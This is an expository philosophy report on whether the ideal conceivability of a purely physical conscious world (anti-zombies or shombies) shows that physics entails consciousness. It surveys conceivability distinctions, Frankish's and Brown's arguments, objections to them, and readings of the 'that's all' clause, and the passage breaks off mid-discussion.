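# Does the Ideal Conceivability of a Purely Physical Conscious World Show That Physics Entails Consciousness?

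## Zombies, conscious physical duplicates and the kinds of conceivability

Physicalism about consciousness is the view that experience is wholly physical; dualism is the view that it is something over and above the physical. One of the best-known arguments for dualism starts from zombies, imaginary creatures that match us particle for particle but feel nothing. The dualist argues that if we can conceive of zombies without contradiction, they are possible, and that if they are possible, experience is not wholly physical. Since the late 1990s several philosophers, among them Peter Marton, Scott Sturgeon, Keith Frankish, Richard Brown and Katalin Balog, have run the reasoning in the opposite direction. They start from a purely physical duplicate of our world that contains consciousness. If that world is coherently conceivable, and conceivability is as good a guide to possibility as the dualist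 thinks, then it seems that zombies are not conceivable after all, and that a complete physical description of our world entails that experience exists. This report asks whether the conceivability of such a world establishes that much.

"Consciousness" here means experience, which David Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, distinguishes from abilities such as telling stimuli apart or reporting information. A being is conscious in his sense when there is something it is like to be that being. There is something it is like to see a vivid green or to feel a sharp pain. Philosophers call truths, properties and concepts "phenomenal" when they concern experience.

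### Physicalism as a claim about duplicate worlds

A possible world is a complete way things could have been, in the sense of metaphysical possibility. Some things that our laws of nature rule out are still metaphysically possible. For example, nothing in our world can travel at a billion metres per second, but something might in a world with different laws. A truth is a priori if one can know it by reasoning alone, as one knows that 2 + 2 = 4, and a posteriori if knowing it takes observation.

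Let P be the conjunction of all truths about our world that can be stated in the vocabulary of a complete, ideal physics. Let Q be any positive truth about experience, such as "someone is conscious" or "someone feels pain". A positive truth stays true whatever is added to the world. "There are no angels" is not positive, because adding an angel would make it false. Let T be the "that's all" clause, the claim that nothing exists beyond what P describes or requires, though philosophers dispute its exact reading. PT is the conjunction of P and T.

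The reason for such a clause is that physicalism is a claim about what our world contains. A physicalist can allow that some other world has the same physics as ours together with additional, non-physical experiences, as Chalmers points out in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*. Bruno Cortesi (2026), in *The Conceivability Wars*, therefore states physicalism in terms of minimal physical duplicates of our world, which are possible worlds that have every physical entity and feature of ours and nothing else. Physicalism is the claim that every such world also duplicates ours with respect to consciousness. In symbols, the claim is □(PT → Q), where the box means "in every possible world". (Cortesi builds T into P, so his P corresponds to PT.) Dualists hold that at least one minimal physical duplicate of our world lacks consciousness.

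The claim that physics entails consciousness leaves open whether consciousness could exist without any physics, for example in a world of spirits. Physicalists need only hold that our physics is enough for it. But a link that holds merely by the laws of nature would not be enough for physicalism. Most dualists agree that in our world a working human brain always comes with experience, but they regard this as a further law. In Saul Kripke's image, God would have had to add that law after finishing all the physics, whereas physicalists think nothing more would have been needed.

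"Entails" has two meanings in this debate. PT necessitates Q if Q is true in every possible world where PT is true. PT entails Q a priori if we can know by reasoning alone that Q is true if PT is. Chalmers distinguishes them because a physicalist must accept that physics necessitates experience but may deny that anyone could work this out from the physics without further observation.

### The zombie argument

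A zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious being that has no experience. It walks, talks and complains of headaches just as its conscious twin does, because its brain does the same things. A zombie world is a minimal physical duplicate of our universe in which nobody is conscious, so PT is true in it and Q is false.

The idea is older than the name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* entry, G. F. Stout described a world of this kind in 1931, in which human bodies build bridges and argue about materialism with no experience anywhere. Stout found it incredible, and meant it to embarrass the view that consciousness has no physical effects. In the 1970s Keith Campbell and Robert Kirk turned similar creatures against physicalism, and Chalmers made the most systematic use of them in his book of 1996. In its simplest form his argument has three premises:

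1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is not physical.

It follows that consciousness is not physical. Premise 1 is about what we can coherently conceive, premise 2 connects that to what is possible, and premise 3 connects what is possible to what our world is made of. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, since physicalism is the claim that every minimal physical duplicate of our world has our consciousness. Most of the controversy is about premises 1 and 2.

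The argument would work equally well with an "invert", whose experience differs slightly from that of its physical twin, or with a partial zombie, which lacks only some experiences. Chalmers therefore states the argument in a general form, replacing "there are zombies" with "P and not Q", where Q can be any phenomenal truth.

### Conscious physical duplicates

In *The anti-zombie argument*, Frankish (2007) introduced a counterpart to the zombie. He calls one thing a bare physical duplicate of another if it shares all the other's physical properties and has no non-physical properties. An anti-zombie is a bare physical duplicate of one of us, living in a universe that is a bare physical duplicate of ours, and it has exactly the experiences we have. PT and Q are therefore both true in an anti-zombie world. We conceive of zombies by imagining consciousness removed while the physics stays in place,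 and of anti-zombies by imagining any non-physical properties we may have removed while consciousness stays in place.

T matters more in this scenario than in the zombie scenario because it makes the imagined world purely physical. Without T, one would be conceiving only of P and Q, which are both true of our own world whether or not dualism is correct. Frankish also stresses that the physics of an anti-zombie world must be metaphysically sufficient for its consciousness. If brain events there merely caused experiences through an extra law, the experiences would be additional items and the duplicate would no longer be bare.

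If physicalism is true, we are anti-zombies. Dualists have to regard anti-zombies as impossible, at least on the formulation of dualism in Brown's *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Dualism*. On that formulation, dualism is the claim that, necessarily, if a world contains consciousness, then our physics is not all there is in that world (□(Q → ¬PT)). A single possible anti-zombie world would refute this claim.

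Frankish calls a conscious physical duplicate an "anti-zombie", and Brown calls it a "shombie". Balog, in *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, writes of "purely physical minds", and adds that "purely physical" excludes only fundamental mental properties, since the phrase would contradict itself if it excluded all mental properties. (Cortesi also records "bright illuminati", from an unpublished manuscript of Balog's.) Frankish later argued that we have no neutral conception of consciousness, so anyone who conceives of a conscious physical duplicate must be using a functional notion, one defined by what a mental state does. Brown keeps his own word because he disagrees, and means his shombies to be conscious in the ordinary sense that people grasp before they have any theory.

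### Three distinctions about conceivability

Roughly, a statement is conceivable when it expresses a coherent hypothesis, one that a priori reasoning cannot rule out. Chalmers refines this with three largely independent distinctions, which give "conceivable" up to eight senses.

Prima facie and ideal conceivability differ in how much reasoning has gone into the verdict. A statement is prima facie conceivable for a person who cannot rule it out a priori on initial consideration. It is ideally conceivable if no amount of better reasoning would rule it out. For over three centuries, nobody could rule out a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, so the theorem's falsity was prima facie conceivable even to the best mathematicians. It was never ideally conceivable, because the theorem had a proof, which Andrew Wiles completed in 1994. "2 + 2 = 5" is conceivable in neither sense, and "there is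 a flying pig" is almost certainly conceivable in both. Ideal conceivability is defined by reasoning that no better reasoning could defeat, rather than by what a perfect reasoner would conclude. A perfect reasoner may be impossible, since for every possible thinker there may be a better one.

A statement is negatively conceivable if a priori reasoning does not rule it out, so a thinker only has to find no contradiction in it. It is positively conceivable if one can coherently imagine a situation that makes it true. The statement that a pig is flying is conceivable in both senses, since anyone can picture a pig in the air. A long arithmetical statement that someone can neither prove nor refute is only negatively conceivable for that person. They may picture mathematicians announcing a proof at a conference, but they are then imagining evidence for the statement rather than its truth.

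Imagination can also mislead, so positive conceivability has a prima facie and an ideal form too. In a puzzle due to José Benardete, an endless series of grim reapers waits for you after noon. The first will kill you at one o'clock if you are still alive, the second at half past twelve, the third at a quarter past, and so on, ever closer to noon. Only a reaper can kill you. Each reaper is easy to imagine, and the whole scene seems to be too. Yet you cannot survive to any moment after noon, because some reaper would have been due to kill you before then. And no reaper can kill you, because you would first have to survive the next one in the series, who acts earlier. Filling in the details of the scene therefore reveals a contradiction.

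Whatever is ideally positively conceivable is also ideally negatively conceivable. Chalmers thinks the converse holds too, but treats it as a substantive claim. Which kind of conceivability an argument uses affects how much its defender has to show. Brown claims only that anti-zombies are ideally negatively conceivable. Balog also defends their negative conceivability, but she reads Chalmers as relying on the positive conceivability of zombies.

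The remaining distinction, between primary and secondary conceivability, goes back to Kripke's work on statements that are necessary but a posteriori. The standard example is "Water is H2O". Chemists had to discover this, but given that it is true, nothing could have been water without being H2O. We can imagine a planet where the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers and lakes is a different compound, XYZ. Whether this is a situation in which water is not H2O depends on how one considers it.

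We can consider a world whose rivers contain XYZ as actual or as counterfactual. We consider it as actual when we suppose that chemists re-examine our own rivers and find XYZ. We should then conclude that water is XYZ and not H2O. We consider it as counterfactual when we hold fixed that our rivers contain H2O and ask what would have been true if they had contained XYZ. On Kripke's account, they would then have contained no water, only something that resembled it.

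The primary intension of a term is a function that gives what the term picks out in each world considered as actual. For "water" it gives H2O in our world and XYZ in the XYZ world, because in both cases the term picks out whatever has the features by which we recognise water. (Strictly, a world considered as actual comes with a marked individual and time, so that words like "I" and "now" have something to refer to.) The secondary intension gives what the term picks out in each world considered as counterfactual, which for "water" is always H2O. Sentences also have both kinds of intension, with truth or falsity as the value. At the XYZ world, "water is not H2O" is true on its primary intension and false on its secondary intension.

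A statement is primarily conceivable if we can conceive that it is actually true, and secondarily conceivable if we can conceive that it might have been true, given how the world is. For example, "water is not H2O" is primarily conceivable, but it is not secondarily conceivable for anyone who knows that water is H2O.

### The conceivability–possibility principle

Premise 2 of the zombie argument is an instance of a general principle that Frankish and others call CP. Morvarid (2020), following Chalmers, formulates it as the claim that any ideally primarily conceivable sentence is primarily possible, meaning that its primary intension is true in some metaphysically possible world. Chalmers distinguishes a version for positive conceivability from one for negative conceivability. The negative version is at least as strong, because it covers everything the positive version does and perhaps more.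 Laura Schroeter, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The 2D Argument Against Materialism*, calls the underlying view modal rationalism.

Each qualification in CP rules out a familiar kind of counterexample. Without "ideally", the principle would imply that Fermat's Last Theorem could have been false, since everyone who thought about it could once conceive of its being false. But mathematical truths hold in all possible worlds. Restricting the principle to ideal conceivability avoids this implication, because ideal reasoning rules out the theorem's being false.

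The word "primarily" is there to handle the cases that Kripke made famous. It is conceivable that water is not H2O, but it is not possible in the ordinary sense. Chalmers responds that there is still a possible world corresponding to what the thinker conceives, one with XYZ in its rivers, and that the primary intension of "water is not H2O" is true at that world. He finds the same pattern in the other standard examples. When one conceives that heat is not the motion of molecules, there is a possible world in which something else causes sensations of heat.

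One could instead try to link secondary conceivability with ordinary possibility. Chalmers does not regard such a principle as false, but it would be of little use to him because secondary conceivability depends on empirical facts. A physicalist could reply that pain has turned out to be a certain brain state, just as water turned out to be H2O, so zombies are not secondarily conceivable. Only primary conceivability can be settled by a priori reasoning alone. CP would also have no content if "better reasoning" just meant reasoning that is more accurate about what is possible. It has to mean better a priori reasoning by ordinary standards, for example, reasoning that detects more hidden contradictions.

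Because CP is restricted to primary intensions, the conceivability of zombies establishes only that the primary intension of "PT and not Q" is true in some world, whereas physicalism is a claim about ordinary, secondary possibility. Chalmers bridges the gap by arguing that the two intensions of phenomenal terms coincide, since anything that feels like pain is pain, and that the physical terms leave at most one way to avoid the dualist's conclusion. This is Russellian monism, on which consciousness depends on an intrinsic nature of matter that physics does not describe.

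### Type-A, type-B and type-C positions

Chalmers sorts physicalists by their response to the zombie argument. Type-A physicalists deny that zombies are conceivable, at least on reflection. Type-B physicalists grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Type-C physicalists hold that zombies seem conceivable to us now but would not on ideal reflection.

Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary illustrates the differences. Mary is a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour vision without ever leaving a black-and-white room, and one day she sees something red. A type-A physicalist, such as David Lewis or Daniel Dennett, holds that she could have known every truth about experience inside the room and that she gains at most a new ability. A type-B physicalist, such as Brian Loar or David Papineau, accepts that she learns something, but holds that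 it is an old fact under a new concept, much as someone might know all about H2O and then discover that it is water. On the type-C view, she appears to us to lack information only because our grasp of the physics or our powers of reasoning fall short. Chalmers mentions Thomas Nagel's comparison with the pre-Socratics, who could not have understood how matter could be energy.

The anti-zombie makes it possible to classify dualists in the same way. Cortesi, drawing on Brown's earlier work, describes a mirror image for each kind of physicalism. Type-A dualists find anti-zombies inconceivable from the start. Type-B dualists find them ideally conceivable but impossible, and type-C dualists expect their apparent conceivability to vanish as knowledge advances. (These labels are not Chalmers's own. His list continues with the letters D to F for views on which consciousness is irreducible.)

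| Position | Zombies (PT and not Q) | Anti-zombies (PT and Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Type-A physicalism | Not conceivable, not possible | Conceivable and possible |
| Type-B physicalism | Ideally conceivable, not possible | Ideally conceivable and possible |
| Type-C physicalism | Conceivable prima facie only, not possible | Ideally conceivable and possible |
| Type-A dualism | Conceivable and possible | Not conceivable, not possible |
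| Type-B dualism | Ideally conceivable and possible | Ideally conceivable, not possible |
| Type-C dualism | Ideally conceivable and possible | Conceivable prima facie only, not possible |

No row has "possible" in both columns because, according to Cortesi, the physical features of our world cannot be both sufficient and insufficient for consciousness. Both type-B positions are therefore incompatible with CP, since each implies that a scenario is ideally conceivable but impossible. The A and C positions are compatible with CP.

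Cortesi and Chalmers draw the border between type-A and type-C physicalism slightly differently. For Cortesi, a type-A physicalist denies that zombies are even prima facie conceivable. Chalmers classifies physicalists by what they think would close the apparent gap between physics and experience. If someone expects us to realise one day that there is nothing to explain beyond the functions of consciousness, such as discrimination, report and the control of behaviour, Chalmers counts them as type A, even if zombies seem conceivable to them now.

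## How the argument runs from a conceivable world to entailment

If CP is true and an anti-zombie world is ideally conceivable, a short derivation leads from there to the conclusion that experiences are physical. Frankish and Brown argued for its earlier steps, and Cortesi set out the later ones in order to criticise them. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. PT and Q are ideally conceivable together.
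2. By CP, a world in which PT and Q are both true is possible.
3. All minimal physical duplicates of our world are alike, so a world in which PT is true and Q is false is impossible.
4. By CP read backwards, "PT and not Q" is not ideally conceivable.
5. So PT entails Q a priori.
6. So each experience is something physical.

### What supports each step

Type-A and type-C dualists reject step 1. Both type-B camps reject the inference in step 2 because it applies CP. Type-B physicalists agree that an anti-zombie world is possible, but only because they think the actual world is one.

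Step 3 moves from a possibility to a necessity. We can usually infer little about other possible cases from one. A blue swan is possible, for example, but it does not follow that every possible swan is blue. The inference works here because PT is so restrictive. Suppose that PT were true in two worlds and that only one of them contained consciousness. Their physics would be the same, so the physics of the conscious world would not be enough for its consciousness, and the consciousness would have to be an addition. But T rules out additions, so there cannot be two such worlds. Without this step, the argument would show only that anti-physicalism is possibly false, which is the conclusion in Cortesi's general statement of it. Russellian monists can resist the step by holding that worlds with the same physical structure may differ in the intrinsic nature of their matter.

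Step 3 amounts to □(PT → Q), and a physicalist who wants only that can stop there. Steps 4 and 5 concern what we could know by reasoning alone. CP implies that whatever is impossible is not ideally conceivable, so anyone who relied on CP in step 2 must also accept this. Type-B physicalists accept the result of step 3 but reject step 4.

Step 5 follows from the definition of negative conceivability. If "PT and not Q" is not ideally negatively conceivable, then a priori reasoning can rule it out, and ruling it out is the same as establishing "if PT then Q". This inference requires the version of CP that covers negative conceivability. If CP held only for positive conceivability, step 4 would show only that nobody can coherently imagine a zombie world.

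Cortesi supports step 6 by reasoning that if experiences were something over and above the entities of an ideal physics, a world with only those entities could not contain experiences. So each experience must be one of those entities, or a sum or set of them. Some physicalists reject this step because they think experiences depend on fundamental physical entities but are distinct from them.

### A model with two worlds

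A model with just two possible worlds helps show which of these claims are in dispute. The bare world has our physics and nothing else, and the enriched world has the same physics plus non-physical experience. P is true in both worlds, and T only in the bare one. Q is true in the enriched world by stipulation, but the model leaves open whether it is also true in the bare world.

The argument needs T, the claim that the physics is all there is. Without T, a dualist can conceive of "P and Q" as easily as a physicalist can, because it is true in the enriched world. Applying CP to "P and Q" then shows that some world has our physics and contains experience, which nobody had denied, but leaves open whether the physics is enough for the experience.

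With T added, everything depends on the bare world:

| Claim | If the bare world is conscious | If the bare world is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q are possible together | True | True |
| PT and Q are possible together (anti-zombies) | True | False |
| PT and not-Q are possible together (zombies) | False | True |
| Necessarily, if PT then Q (physicalism) | True | False |
| Necessarily, if Q then not PT (dualism, in Brown's formulation) | False | True |

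Frankish (2005), in *The anti-zombie argument for physicalism*, calls the bare world "the P-world". On his account, people who conceive of zombies and people who conceive of anti-zombies disagree about whether its inhabitants are conscious, so they are describing the same world in incompatible ways. This is why he claims that the two scenarios cannot both be possible.

The last two rows of the table always have opposite values, but only because the model has exactly one bare world. If it had two, one conscious and one not, physicalism and dualism as stated there would both be false. If it had none, both would be trivially true, because PT would never be true. Step 3 rules out the first case. The second comes up in an objection from interactionist dualism, discussed below.

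### Frankish's anti-zombie argument

In his 2007 paper Frankish copied the form of the zombie argument line by line:

1. Anti-zombies are conceivable.
2. If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If anti-zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is physical.
4. So consciousness is physical.

"Conceivable" has the same sense here as in Chalmers's argument. Frankish supports the first premise by saying that the description of a bare physical twin in whom "the lights are on inside" seems to him as coherent as the description of a zombie. The second premise is an application of CP, so nobody who uses CP to argue that zombies are possible can object to it.

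If an anti-zombie world is possible, then consciousness in our world is physical. By definition, an anti-zombie world has the same microphysical features as ours, namely the same laws and the same distribution of basic physical properties. Also by definition, these features are metaphysically sufficient for the consciousness in that world. Any world with these features must therefore have the same consciousness, so they are sufficient for consciousness in our world too.

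Frankish then assumes that if the physics of a world is metaphysically sufficient for its consciousness, its consciousness is physical. He finds only one view that conflicts with this assumption, on which experiences are distinct from anything physical but laws of nature tie them to the physical with metaphysical necessity. Physics would then necessitate experience without experience being physical. Defenders of the zombie argument cannot accept this view, because we can conceive of those laws failing, and CP would be false if those laws held in every possible world.

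Frankish concludes that consciousness is physical in our world, but he does not claim that it has to be physical wherever it occurs. The argument shows at most that our microphysics is enough for consciousness, and something else might be enough too. This leaves room for multiple realization, the idea that different kinds of stuff can underlie the same mental state. For example, functionalists, who identify a mental state by its causal role, can accept the argument and still hold that a non-physical state plays the role of pain in some other world.

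Frankish designed the argument to neutralise the zombie argument rather than to prove physicalism. Since zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible, we must reject CP, the conceivability of zombies or the conceivability of anti-zombies. Defenders of the zombie argument have to reject the conceivability of anti-zombies, so they must show both that the idea of a zombie is coherent and that the idea of an anti-zombie is incoherent. Type-B physicalists will reject CP, which Frankish finds the most natural lesson. Type-A physicalists can keep CP, endorse the anti-zombie argument and conclude that zombies are inconceivable.

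Frankish thinks that anyone who takes the type-A option needs a reason for thinking that zombies are inconceivable, and that this reason must not rest on the conceivability of anti-zombies or be enough by itself to refute dualism. He suggests that functionalism might provide one. If experiences are functional states, a creature that functions exactly as we do cannot lack them. Functionalism does not imply that these states are physical, but the anti-zombie argument could be used to show that they are. Frankish doubts that anyone would use it for this, because there is a simpler inductive argument. Every other functional property we know of seems to have a physical basis, so if experiences are functional, they probably do too.

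### Whether we might have two kinds of consciousness

One might object that the argument shows only that we have a physical form of consciousness, and that we may also have a second, non-physical set of experiences that are otherwise just like the first. Frankish replies that this idea may not be coherent, that there is no reason to believe it, and that simplicity counts heavily against it.

Simplicity is a good reason to ignore the suggestion that we have both kinds of experience, but it does not make the suggestion contradictory. Still, the objection barely weakens the derivation. If we had both kinds of experience, our world would be the enriched one, but the bare world would still be conscious, so PT would still entail that someone feels pain. It would not follow that every experience in our world is physical.

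In *Physicalism or Anti-Physicalism*, Baysan and Wildman develop the idea of two kinds of consciousness into a positive account. On their disjunctive view, a creature is conscious if it has a physical property that makes it conscious, a non-physical property that does so, or both. Consciousness itself has possible physical instances and possible non-physical ones. They see nothing wrong with a creature having both properties, because one fact can have two complete explanations. For example, someone who home-schools a son and a daughter is a home-schooling parent because of the son, and equally because of the daughter.

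They grant CP and the conceivability of anti-zombies, but deny that the possibility of anti-zombies would make consciousness physical. (They also reject the corresponding premise about zombies.) They support the denial with three cases. The first involves twins, here called Ann and Beth. Ann is conscious only because of a non-physical property. Beth has all of Ann's physical properties and no non-physical ones, plus one additional physical property that makes her conscious. Beth satisfies the wording of Frankish's definition of a bare duplicate, which excludes additional properties "of a non-physical kind" but does not mention additional physical ones. So an anti-zombie twin of Ann is possible even though Ann's own consciousness is not physical.

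This case depends on a gap in the wording more than on a flaw in the argument. Frankish counts a property as physical only if it is microphysical or could not vary while the microphysics stayed the same. So if Beth matches Ann in every microphysical respect, she cannot have a physical property that Ann lacks. His 2005 version also said explicitly that a duplicate matches the original in "all and only" its microphysical aspects. T closes the gap too, since a world with extra physical ingredients is not a world with our physics and nothing else. Baysan and Wildman themselves remark that a duplicate with extra physical properties is hardly a proper duplicate.

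Their second case therefore uses minimal duplicates. Ann now has both kinds of consciousness, and her minimal duplicate has only the physical kind. An anti-zombie twin of Ann is then possible, even though Ann is conscious partly because of something non-physical. Frankish set this possibility aside on grounds of simplicity, but PT still entails Q in this case, for the same reason as before.

In the third case, a mixed world, Ann's consciousness is purely physical and Carl's is purely non-physical. A minimal duplicate of Ann is conscious, so an anti-zombie is possible, but a minimal duplicate of Carl feels nothing. In such a world PT entails "someone is conscious" but does not entail "Carl is in pain", so it matters which truth about experience takes the place of Q. If one conceives only of a bare world where someone is conscious, one can derive at most that our physics is enough for some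 consciousness. To derive more, one has to conceive of a bare world that contains every experience in ours. Frankish's definition requires this, because his anti-zombies inhabit a duplicate of our whole universe and have exactly the experiences we have. If our world were mixed, no anti-zombie world in this sense would be possible, since Carl's duplicate would lack his experiences.

The disjunctive view also gives dualists a way to explain why anti-zombies seem conceivable. Baysan and Wildman introduce "Bizarro twins", almost exact physical duplicates with opposite kinds of consciousness. They compare the twins to two cereal bowls that are physically alike except for whatever makes one green and the other purple. If our consciousness is non-physical, our Bizarro twins have a slightly different physical make-up that is enough to make them conscious. A dualist can then say that purely physical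 conscious beings are conceivable and possible, but are duplicates of our Bizarro twins rather than of us. A physicalist can say the same about zombies, so both can keep CP.

A dualist who argues this way rejects step 1 on the ground that people mistake a near duplicate for an exact one. But defenders of step 1 stipulate that the duplicate is exact. The dualist would have to explain why our physics is not enough for consciousness when a slightly different physics would be, and the disjunctive view does not explain this.

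### Whether the argument begs the question against interactionist dualism

Interactionist dualists believe that non-physical experiences affect the brain, so that a pain, for instance, helps cause a hand to move. If they are right, a purely physical world with the same physical laws and initial arrangement of matter as ours would soon diverge from ours, because it would have no experiences to intervene. It seems to follow that no purely physical world could match ours over time. PT would then be impossible, and the question of whether the bare world is conscious would not arise.

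The zombie argument faces a similar complaint from John Perry, who argued that it tacitly assumes epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences have no physical effects. Otherwise, he argued, removing consciousness would change the physics. Chalmers (2004), in *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions*, replied that many philosophers who reject epiphenomenalism accept one or the other of the argument's premises. Ned Block and Brian Loar, for example, accept that zombies are conceivable, and David Lewis accepts the step from conceivability to possibility. Chalmers added that even interactionists, who hold that minds fill causal gaps in the physical world, can accept that zombies are possible. In a zombie world, those gaps might remain empty, or something else might fill them. Empty gaps would leave some physical events unexplained, but Chalmers does not think that makes such a world metaphysically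 impossible.

The defender of anti-zombies can use part of this reply. If something non-physical filled the gaps, T would be false, and if an additional physical process filled them, the physics would no longer be ours. But a world where the gaps remain empty can have exactly our physical history and nothing else. An interactionist who relies on such worlds to allow for zombies therefore admits that a bare world is possible. The question is still whether that world is conscious.

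Frankish answers the objection differently. He concedes that assuming interactionism is false may be worse in an argument against dualism than in an argument for it. He also notes that interactionists can repair the zombie argument by considering a world that looks like ours and has the same experiences, but is causally closed, meaning that nothing non-physical affects its physical events. Wherever a mind intervenes in our world, a physical substitute produces the same effect in that one. If a physical duplicate of the closed world without consciousness is conceivable, then by CP it is possible, and consciousness in the closed world is not physical. Physicalists believe that the closed world is our own, so this conclusion would refute their view.

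The anti-zombie argument can be repaired in the same way. We conceive of a bare physical duplicate of the closed world whose inhabitants have all the experiences of the original inhabitants, and conclude that consciousness in the closed world is physical. To extend this conclusion to our world, we would need to add that our world is causally closed, which a priori reasoning cannot establish. So the repaired argument does not refute interactionism, but it does cancel whatever support the repaired zombie argument gave to dualism, which is all Frankish claims for it.

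### Brown's two stages

Brown argues against dualism first and for physicalism only afterwards. His first target is the dualist's claim that necessarily, if Q then not PT, which a single shombie (anti-zombie) world would refute. This stage has four premises:

1. PT and Q are conceivable together.
2. If so, the primary intension of "PT and Q" is true in some possible world.
3. If so, its secondary intension is also true in some possible world.
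4. If so, dualism is false.

The third premise has no counterpart in Frankish's argument, which leaves out the two kinds of intension for simplicity. Brown, like Chalmers, needs it to get from primary to ordinary possibility.

At the end of this stage Brown has refuted the claim that consciousness always requires something non-physical, but he has not yet shown that every world with our physics is conscious. In the two-world model the second result follows from the first, because there is only one bare world. Brown argues from the nature of identity instead of assuming this. He takes T to mean that everything in the shombie world is identical to something physical. Since that world contains pain, some physical property there, however complex, is identical to pain.

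He then appeals to Kripke's argument that true identities hold necessarily. Everything is necessarily identical to itself, so x is necessarily identical to x. If x is y, whatever is true of x is true of y, so x is necessarily identical to y. In the shombie world, pain is a physical property, so that property is pain in every world. Our world has the same physics, so it has that property too, and pain is physical here as well.

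The appeal to identity also explains why there cannot be both a conscious and an unconscious bare world. The unconscious one would have to contain the physical property without the pain, which is impossible if they are the same property. Someone could accept the first stage of Brown's argument but resist the second by denying that identities are necessary. People who deny this usually question whether we understand what it is for a thing in one world to be identical to a thing in another. Brown thinks this shows that we can conceive of an identity in a single world without having a view on whether it is necessary.

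That matters to Brown because Marton and Sturgeon started from the conceivability of the claim that physics necessitates consciousness, which is a claim about all possible worlds. Brown wants to start from one world and derive the necessity later. A reader of his blog post *The Conceivability of Shombies* doubted that this was possible. The reader suggested that to conceive of a zombie, we need only find one world where the physics occurs without consciousness, whereas to conceive of a shombie, we have to establish that no such world exists. The reader compared this to the difference between finding one white crow and finding out that all crows are black.

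Gualtiero Piccinini, who has defended a similar argument, replied that the two scenarios are logically on a par. On the standard logic of necessity, if either a zombie world or a shombie world is possible, the other is not. The reader accepted this but maintained that one claim could still be harder to establish than the other. Brown answers this point more directly by saying that we conceive of one world where consciousness is completely physical, and only then infer, from the necessity of identity and the logic of necessity, that there are no zombie worlds. This answer is sound if T can be stated as a fact about that one world. But if T is itself a claim about what must be so in every world with our physics, the comparison with crows still applies.

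## What the "that's all" clause says

So far T has been the loose claim that nothing exists beyond what P describes or requires. How we make T precise determines whether someone who conceives of an anti-zombie is thinking about one world or about all possible worlds.

### Why physicalists need the clause

Someone who knew all the physical truths about our world could not deduce from them that there are no angels. *Total Logic* (2014) uses this example to explain why physicalists should not simply claim that the physical facts entail all the facts. If there are no angels, that fact is compatible with physicalism, but the physical facts do not entail it. Balog also mentions general truths, such as "every gold cube has a volume smaller than one cubic metre". Even a list of all the gold cubes would leave open whether there are others.

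The same goes for the additional, non-physical experiences that physicalists can allow in other worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience Physicalism* gives the example of "epiphenomenal ectoplasm", a pure experience that affects nothing. If physicalism were the claim that every physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate in all respects, it would wrongly imply that a physical duplicate with added ectoplasm is impossible. Hawthorne points out in *Blocking Definitions of Materialism* that materialists should admit that ghosts are possible.

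To solve this problem, Frank Jackson restricted the claim to minimal physical duplicates, a notion Cortesi also uses. In Jackson's words, such a world contains "nothing more by way of kinds and particulars than it must" to match ours physically. The ectoplasm world is not a counterexample, because it could lack its ectoplasm without differing physically.

Chalmers proposed restricting the truths that the physics has to necessitate, rather than adding a clause to the physics as Jackson does. He considers all physical duplicates of our world, minimal or not, but requires only that they have all the positive features of ours. The ectoplasm world meets this requirement because it has everything our world has and more.

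### Five readings

Philosophers have spelled out "that's all" in at least five ways:

- On the minimality reading, which comes from Jackson and which Chalmers uses, T is the claim that the world is a minimal world satisfying P. It contains nothing that it does not have to contain for P to be true.
- On the bareness reading, which comes from Frankish, T is the claim that nothing in the world has a non-physical property, where "physical" has the sense he gives it: microphysical, or unable to vary without a microphysical difference.
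- On the necessitation reading, T is the claim that P necessitates every positive truth. Brown calls the conjunction of P with this clause PTR. In symbols, it is P ∧ ∀r(r → □(P → r)), where r ranges over positive propositions.
- On the identity reading, which Brown prefers, T is the claim that everything that exists is identical to some physical property, however complex. He calls the conjunction of P with this clause PTE: P ∧ ∀y(∃x(x = y) → ∃p(p = y)). Here "∃x(x = y)" means that y exists, and p ranges over physical properties and conjunctions of them.
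- On the fundamentality reading, which fits Balog's use of "purely physical", T is the claim that P is the whole fundamental truth. P covers every fundamental entity, property and law, and anything else that exists is derivative.

### A world of four particles

In a tiny imaginary world, three particles form a triangle and hold up a fourth, and together the four compose a table. P gives the properties and positions of the particles and the laws they obey, but it does not mention tables. A second world has the same particles and table, plus an angel with no physical properties. P is true in both worlds, but T should be true only in the first, so a good reading of T has to allow the table and exclude the angel.

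Now let Q be "something feels a tingle". (Four particles are too few to make a brain, but that does not affect the logic.) Physicalists think a tingle would be related to the particles much as the table is, while dualists think it would be an addition, like the angel. We should not define T in a way that settles which of them is right.

On a very strict reading, T means that nothing exists except what P mentions. P does not mention tingles, so PT would contradict Q, which would settle the question by making conscious physical duplicates inconceivable. But P does not mention tables either, so by the same reasoning a purely physical world could not contain a table. We would therefore learn nothing about consciousness from the contradiction, which is why Balog excludes only fundamental mental properties from her purely physical minds.

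A very loose reading fails in the opposite way. Suppose T allowed anything the particles bring about, even through an extra law of nature. A dualist who thinks such a law links brains to experiences could then grant that PT and Q are conceivable together, and even true together. That would not settle whether the particles are enough for the tingle, since the law might have been different. Frankish's requirement of metaphysical sufficiency rules this reading out.

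### Readings that involve other possible worlds

All five readings avoid these extremes, but some of them build a claim about other worlds into T. The necessitation reading does so most plainly. If there is a tingle, then "something feels a tingle" is a positive truth, so by T the particles necessitate it, and □(P → Q) follows immediately. The step is this short because anyone who conceives of PTR and Q together has already supposed that every possible world with these particles contains a tingle. The comparison with crows therefore applies, since one has to suppose something about the whole flock.

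To conclude that P really necessitates Q, one also needs the rule, from the modal logic S5, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. Brown accepts the rule but thinks an argument of this form assumes what is at issue. He compares it to the ontological argument, which infers God's existence from the possibility of a necessary God. Chalmers objects to conceiving such claims for related reasons, discussed below with CP.

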